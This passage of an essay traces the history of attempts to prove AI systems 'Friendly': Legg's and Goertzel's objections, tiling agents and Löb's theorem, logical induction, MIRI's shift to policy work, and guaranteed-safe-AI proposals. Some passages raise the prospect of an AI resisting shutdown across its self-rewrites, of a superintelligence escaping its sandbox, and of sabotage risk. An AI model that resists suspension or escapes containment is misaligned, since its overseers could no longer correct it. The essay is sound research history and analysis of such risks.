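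The weakness in this argument is that one can prove "if this AI is powerful, it is safe" without proving that the AI is powerful. The theorem in "Knowability of FAI" avoids the problem in a similar way, because it makes no claim about how good the AI's model of the world will be.

Legg did prove a related result about prediction in his doctoral thesis, and it shows where the limit lies. Consider programs that try to learn a sequence of 0s and 1s by guessing each next digit, and count a sequence as learned if the guesses are eventually always right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The argument can be put in three steps:

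1. For any predictor, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor guesses. A program to produce it only has to be slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more.
2. Suppose a fixed set of sound axioms could prove, for arbitrarily large *n*, that some particular predictor is this good. A short program could then search through all the proofs and output the first such predictor it found. Apart from a fixed amount of code, it would need only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* digits to write in binary.
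3. For large *n*, that program would be far shorter than *n*, yet it would produce something whose complexity is at least about *n*. This is a contradiction, because complexity is by definition the length of the shortest program that will do.

Very powerful predictors therefore exist, but above some level of power no proof from those axioms can identify one. This is a serious obstacle to proving that an AI will succeed at whatever it tries, but not to proving what it will try to do, unless that proof relies on the AI first learning to recognise something, such as a human being, in a world of unlimited complexity.

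### The race

In 2008, Legg raised another, more practical objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood it, Yudkowsky planned to solve Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought researchers would probably miss important things without a concrete design to work on. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so someone else would build one first.

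Yudkowsky replied that the two problems cannot be separated. He described work on Friendly AI as AI work in which the researcher has ruled out large parts of the design space as unstable, and said that "do the right thing" is not a module someone can add at the end. He compared the difficulty to a sheer wall whose height does not depend on how much time the climber has, and said that a researcher who keeps looking at rivals will not see what the problem requires.

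Legg pointed out that this made his objection stronger, because a small group attempting a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods was unlikely to finish first. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its builders had never thought about safety. He advised making the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

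A commenter whom Legg addressed as Vladimir replied that provability does not mean an excessively high standard: "it is about knowing what you are doing—like, at all." Vladimir argued that someone who knows that a plan has a 1 per cent chance of working already has a design for a Friendly AI, though a poor one, and should use it if disaster is otherwise almost certain. Vladimir objected to people who merely feel that their plan might work.

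He compared this to guessing a 150-bit cryptographic key when one knows the first 100 bits. About a quadrillion possibilities remain. Learning ten more bits reduces them to about a trillion, a thousandfold improvement that still leaves practically no chance of a correct guess. On this view, improving the safety of somebody else's AI at the last minute would achieve nothing unless it made the AI fully safe.

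The comparison settles the matter only if Friendliness is like a key, where nearly right is as bad as completely wrong. Another commenter thought a range of outcomes was more likely, some much better than others. If so, partial precautions have value and Legg's advice is sound. Neither side offered much evidence on this point. Vladimir partly accepted Legg's other claim, that a concrete design helps. He agreed that thinking about how to build an AI might produce technical insights, as long as it remained a way of learning about Friendliness.

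### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AI project OpenCog, had once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute and was still one of its advisers. When he blogged about his work, readers influenced by the institute told him that building an AI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He responded in October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published on its website.

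The Scary Idea is that advanced AI is highly likely to end the human race unless its builders start from a provably safe design. Goertzel could not find a clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one from four claims. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon end up with values that leave people out. An AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, which he calls a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff will probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

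He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over time, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to study early systems.

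Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. Mathematics applies to a physical computer only through assumptions about physics, and physicists revise their theories. No theorem can exclude the possibility that, for example, an alien race is waiting to eat us as soon as we reach an IQ of 333. These points are correct, but Yudkowsky had already conceded this in "Knowability of FAI".

Goertzel's objection about goals is harder to answer. Even with a proof that a certain kind of AI will always pursue goal G, nobody knows how to turn "Friendliness" into a precise G. Human values are vague and changing, and people understand them largely through experience and empathy rather than explicit statements. Goertzel expected an AI to learn them best by interacting with people, a process whose results are hard to guarantee. He considered Yudkowsky's answer, extrapolated volition, "incredibly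 infeasible", and a proof would still need an exact description of the extrapolation.

Goertzel then asked whether an AI could provably stay close to its original goal if somebody managed to write the goal down. He thought his own GOLEM design might be a path to such an AI, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would have to be unpredictable in some fundamental way. Michael Wilson had described nearly the same position in 2005, except that he believed a practical design could be found. The chess argument shows that an AI's actions can be unpredictable while its goal stays fixed. This only partly answers Goertzel, who doubted that a practical system's goal would provably stay fixed.

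His alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He also considered the harm of waiting, since advanced AI might cure diseases that kill people every day. Yudkowsky had started from the same concern in the 1990s. The plan depends heavily on a gradual takeoff, because experiments help only if the experimenters survive the early failures and the results still apply to much more capable systems.

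### From the proved design to the running program

By January 2013 the same disagreement had produced another critique on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author argued that even a correct theory of Friendliness would not produce a provably Friendly machine, because real programs need shortcuts and compromises. They compared the institute's hoped-for design with AIXI, which is mathematically perfect but has led only to toy systems and would need extensive changes to be practical. A proof about the ideal design would not cover the program that people actually ran, and the proof itself might be wrong.

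Chip verification suggests a partial reply to the first point. Engineers can prove properties of a circuit's actual layout, and AI builders could likewise prove theorems about the running code. Every shortcut would then need its own proof. But this reopens Wilson and Goertzel's disagreement over whether a program efficient enough to be useful can be simple enough to verify. Machine checking also makes an invalid proof step unlikely, though it cannot detect a false assumption or a badly chosen goal.

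Sotala and his co-author wanted the institute to consider safety measures for the untidy systems that others were likely to build first. They preferred a 40 per cent chance of achieving 40 per cent safety to a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying the figures gives 16 per cent for the first option and 10 per cent for the second. They accepted that theory might be the only hope if the first advanced AI was certain to improve itself explosively, but they did not think anyone knew that it was.

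In the comments, Yudkowsky denied that he was seeking perfect safety. He was concerned that an independent chance of failure at each rewrite would make disaster practically certain over a billion rewrites. Avoiding this repeated risk seemed possible on a computer chip, because a chip is a highly predictable environment. He added that people who are satisfied with a 40 per cent chance of success never examine their plan closely enough to discover that the real figure is about zero. If he was right, the 16 per cent in the comparison is fictitious. But his argument applies to an AI that rewrites itself a vast number of times without outside correction, and the critics were unsure that this would happen.

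Someone then asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong. Another commenter recommended many layers of security, so that one error would not bring down the whole system. Yudkowsky accepted such measures only as fallbacks. Builders might specify some behaviour that a Friendly AI should never show, and shut the AI down if it appeared. He thought they should then abandon the whole approach rather than patch the fault and carry on, as careless builders would. For this safeguard to survive self-modification, the AI would have to prefer being suspended and examined to continuing with its plans, and keep that preference through every rewrite of itself. Yudkowsky called this a hard open problem in its own right.

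## The mathematics of self-trust and the state of proof, 2013–2026

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem of keeping an invariant, which takes up half of the January 2005 list. Their paper, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", is about agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obvious design is an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal, but such an agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

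### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its copy

Suppose the agent reasons in a theory T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic. It has a goal G, and it performs an action *b* only if T proves that *b* leads to G. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will meet situations that have not come up yet. So it has to argue in general terms:

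1. The successor will do *b* only if T proves that *b* leads to G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So any *b* that the successor does will lead to G.

T itself would have to prove step 2, because the agent acts only on proofs in T. This is so even though the step looks harmless for an agent that already relies on T for everything it does. If □φ means "T proves φ", the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "*b* leads to G".

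In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. The agent can therefore establish step 2 for a particular action only if it could already prove that the action leads to G. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the result by saying that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Kurt Gödel's methods supply such a sentence for any φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

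1. If T proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ, and the two together give φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. That is exactly what ψ states, so T proves ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it proves □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem shows that a theory able to prove its own consistency would also prove that 0 = 1. In 2005 Yudkowsky was willing to accept a proof conditional on the consistency of arithmetic. Adding that condition to T as an axiom produces a stronger theory, but a successor that uses the stronger theory raises the same problem.

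The trouble also arises outside formal arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from three common assumptions about belief: an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it holds those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. Many models of agents in game theory and computer science build on logics with these assumptions, and the standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences like ψ. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this.

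Some critics with experience in program analysis doubted that an AI would ever need step 2. They argued that it could choose successors whose code is easy to analyse and check each one in detail, as verification tools already do. MIRI's researchers replied that the first version of an AI cannot examine the millionth, because a far more intelligent version will design it on principles the first does not understand. The first version can only argue that each version builds safe successors because it was built by one that builds only safe successors. Yudkowsky's 2005 definition of Friendliness relies on this induction, which the AI cannot carry out without step 2.

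### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but the agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor by this method.

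An AI that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can therefore rewrite itself a thousand times. The builders can choose any starting number, but they have to choose it in advance. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that each successor can prove strictly less than its predecessor, which is odd for an AI that is supposed to be improving itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two technical ways to do better. One is an endless sequence of theories, each of which can show that the next is reliable. An AI using it would never run out of theories, but they would still get weaker.

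The other, called parametric polymorphism, lets every version use the same theory. The theory mentions an unspecified whole number κ and has an axiom that if κ is above zero, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose the agent must prove that there will be no disaster in the next κ steps. Its successor starts one step later and acts only on a proof that its own next κ steps are safe. From this, the agent may conclude that the first κ − 1 of those steps are safe. It checks the present step directly, which completes the proof for all κ steps.

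Löb's theorem does not block this, because the agent concludes slightly less than its successor has proved. The drawback is that the agent never establishes outright that its theory is reliable. A goal with no time limit, such as eventually getting an old lady across the street, is harder to handle, because the axiom gives the agent no reason for trust when κ is zero.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a more drastic approach, in which the second agent is allowed to think but not act, like an assistant that only proves theorems. For a self-modifying AI, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. That might be a sensible precaution, but it avoids the problem of general self-modification instead of solving it.

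### How much the toy model was meant to prove

Yudkowsky introduced the draft in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he called its content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The draft's main results assume a deterministic world and an agent with unlimited computing power. It extends them to probabilities only crudely, and Yudkowsky considered the problems it left open deeper than the Löbian obstacle.

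One of these problems is that probabilistic reasoning, unlike logic, is not monotonic. A new premise never invalidates a proof, so it does not matter who found the proof or why, but new evidence can change a probability. Suppose an untrusted part of the AI recommends a rewrite and supplies ten true facts in its favour. The expected value may look excellent until someone mentions an eleventh fact. Checking the calculation is not enough, because the untrusted part can bias the result by choosing which facts to supply.

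The other problem is that a real agent cannot search all possible successors for the best one. If it accepts any successor that is good enough, it may settle for one far worse than another it could have found. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed that a program rewrite itself when it can prove that switching now is better than searching further, but Yudkowsky thought this rule left too much unspecified.

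Yudkowsky defended the unrealistic model by analogy with chess. He argued that someone who can't explain how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical player. A commenter objected that the paper's model might be only one of ten billion equally plausible ones, and that one could just as well study the Chinese economy, which also improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that he would welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping its basic values fixed, because any exact model at least shows what it leaves out.

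That is a good reason to write the first such paper, but a weaker reason to expect the results to apply to the AI that people eventually build. Hibbard pointed out in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from a shift away from logic and towards statistical learning. The theorems still hold, but the most capable systems since then have not been agents that require a proof before acting.

Around the same time, MIRI's staff denied that they were promising a provably Friendly AI. They said they used mathematical logic because it was expressive enough for toy models, which could give some insight into problems that nobody yet knew how to state. Testing and failure analysis required more knowledge of the eventual system than anyone had. Some readers suspected that MIRI had changed its reasons for the research programme without changing the programme itself, and they had some grounds, since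 Yudkowsky had written in 2008 about a provably correct Friendly AI. But "Knowability of FAI" had already disclaimed certainty about the physical world, so the staff were right that MIRI had never offered a guarantee of good outcomes.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records an October 2013 discussion of what should count as enough assurance. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky said he trusted them for what they guarantee. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel had gone well, he would bet on the next one. But ten thousand successes in simulation and one attempt in the real world are not draws from the same barrel, especially if the AI has become superintelligent in between.

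Yudkowsky said he would happily accept a 99.99999 per cent statistical guarantee, and that this is what having a Friendly AI would look like, but he didn't believe testing could get anyone even to 90 per cent. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared the task to sending a probe to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add redundant hardware. Steinhardt doubted that the example generalised, because space contains little that could disturb a probe.

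Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a Friendly AI could contain a vision system that had learned from data. Yudkowsky was comfortable with that if people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs. He was much more nervous about learned components that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI's own code. So he did not require a proof about every component. But this distinction helps only if builders keep the two kinds of component separate. In a modern language model, the same trained network stores what it has learned and produces the actions.

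### Replacing proof with calibrated belief

MIRI's most substantial attempt to go beyond logic was *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it might give a probability of about 10 per cent to the statement that some distant digit of π is a 7, and revise this after further calculation.

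"Logical Induction" treats each probability as a price. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept pricing an easily recognised series of theorems at 40 cents, for example, a trader could buy shares in them all and profit without limit. The prices must therefore rise towards a dollar, often long before the theorems are proved.

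This allows an approximate form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to a proof system, which cannot in general prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true". Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be above 90 per cent, is at least about 90 per cent.

Self-referring sentences no longer cause a contradiction either. One such sentence is true exactly if its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and worth a dollar, so traders would buy it, and if the price were higher, it would be worthless, so they would sell. For large *n*, the price on that day is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. The method requires traders to adjust their orders smoothly as the price changes. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling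 at 50 cents, a similar sentence with that threshold would have no stable price.

A logical inductor also comes to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, however long, will fail. This is the useful belief for most purposes, although the inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow and cannot concentrate on the question that matters for a decision. It also behaves well only eventually, and they proved that no computable rule gives the waiting time. If such a rule existed, one could determine whether any given statement is provable by waiting that long and checking the statement's price, but no algorithm can do this for every statement.

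The delay is serious for a self-modifying AI, which needs to know before making a particular rewrite that its confidence is justified, because one early mistake might corrupt its goals for good. Calibration also doesn't solve the problem of repeated risks. An AI with well-calibrated confidence of 99.9 per cent in each of a billion rewrites should still expect about a million mistakes. The theorem also concerns the later beliefs of the same algorithm, whereas the AI has to judge a successor with a different design.

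Later work has narrowed the gap a little. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers algorithms that estimate quantities from informal arguments. Such an algorithm might change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing it, and Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this. But nobody understood the algorithm clearly enough to test the idea. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not handle properly. They use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but nobody had a positive result to replace it until this paper.

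### MIRI's change of course

By then MIRI had stopped treating this research as its main work. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013, moved to a more engineering-heavy approach between 2017 and 2020, and then made policy and public communication its priority. The *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI research.

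Soon afterwards MIRI eliminated its team of theorists, Agent Foundations, as Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. In December MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", though MIRI still supported some of that research. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves, said that the team had been an excellent investment and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

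None of this shows that the mathematics is a dead end. The reason MIRI gave was a lack of time, and Legg had warned in 2008 that time would run out.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a much wider group, with members at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and other universities, again called for proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards and should ask at least as much of comparably dangerous AI. Developers would have to show that any system above some level of risk or capability is safe. The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

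For a program that controls a drug pump, the model describes how each dose changes the drug level in the patient's blood, and the specification sets a maximum level. The verifier then proves that no sequence of doses the program can deliver will raise the level above that maximum.

This reverses Yudkowsky's decision to prove something about how the AI chooses and nothing about its effects. A guarantee about effects is more useful to the patient, but the proof then depends on the designers' model. If the patient's kidneys clear the drug more slowly than the model allows, the patient may die of an overdose even though the proof is valid.

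Engineers can reduce that risk for a pump by measuring many patients and adding a safety margin. Doing the same is far harder for an AI that writes software, negotiates with people and changes what they believe. A model of its effects would have to include much of society, so the complaint about "planet-scale social science" applies here too. The approach therefore looks most promising for systems with a narrow job, or for limited properties of broader ones. For instance, guaranteeing that an AI cannot send data out of a particular computer requires a model of the computer and its surroundings, but no theory of human values.

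### Finding the proof and stating the theorem

In 2006 Yudkowsky described theorem provers that needed a human engineer to choose the intermediate steps. By July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could solve some hard problems without that help. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step.

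That makes it more plausible that an untrusted AI could supply the proofs in the 2005 programme. As Yudkowsky said in the 2013 conversation, it doesn't matter what produces a proof, unless the producer is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox.

There is no such checker for a specification. If an AI proposes a formal definition of Friendliness, Lean can check what follows from it, but not whether the definition captures what people meant. People first translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

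So for Friendliness as a whole, writing the specification now looks harder than finding the proof. For narrower properties, finding the proof may still be the main obstacle, because today's leading models are vast networks of learned numbers. Developers train these networks to perform well, and nothing in that process makes them easy to reason about, even for an AI that is good at proofs. Michael Wilson, by contrast, wanted to design an AI from the start so that people could prove things about it.

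Developers therefore seek assurance about trained models instead by testing how they behave, monitoring what they do, and arguing from the results that the risk is low. Outsiders can then examine the argument. In March METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an Anthropic report dated August 2026 includes a formal model of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

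Arguments of this kind depend on tests of particular models, and those tests are weak evidence about a much more capable successor. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would still hold after the AI became far more intelligent than the people who built it.
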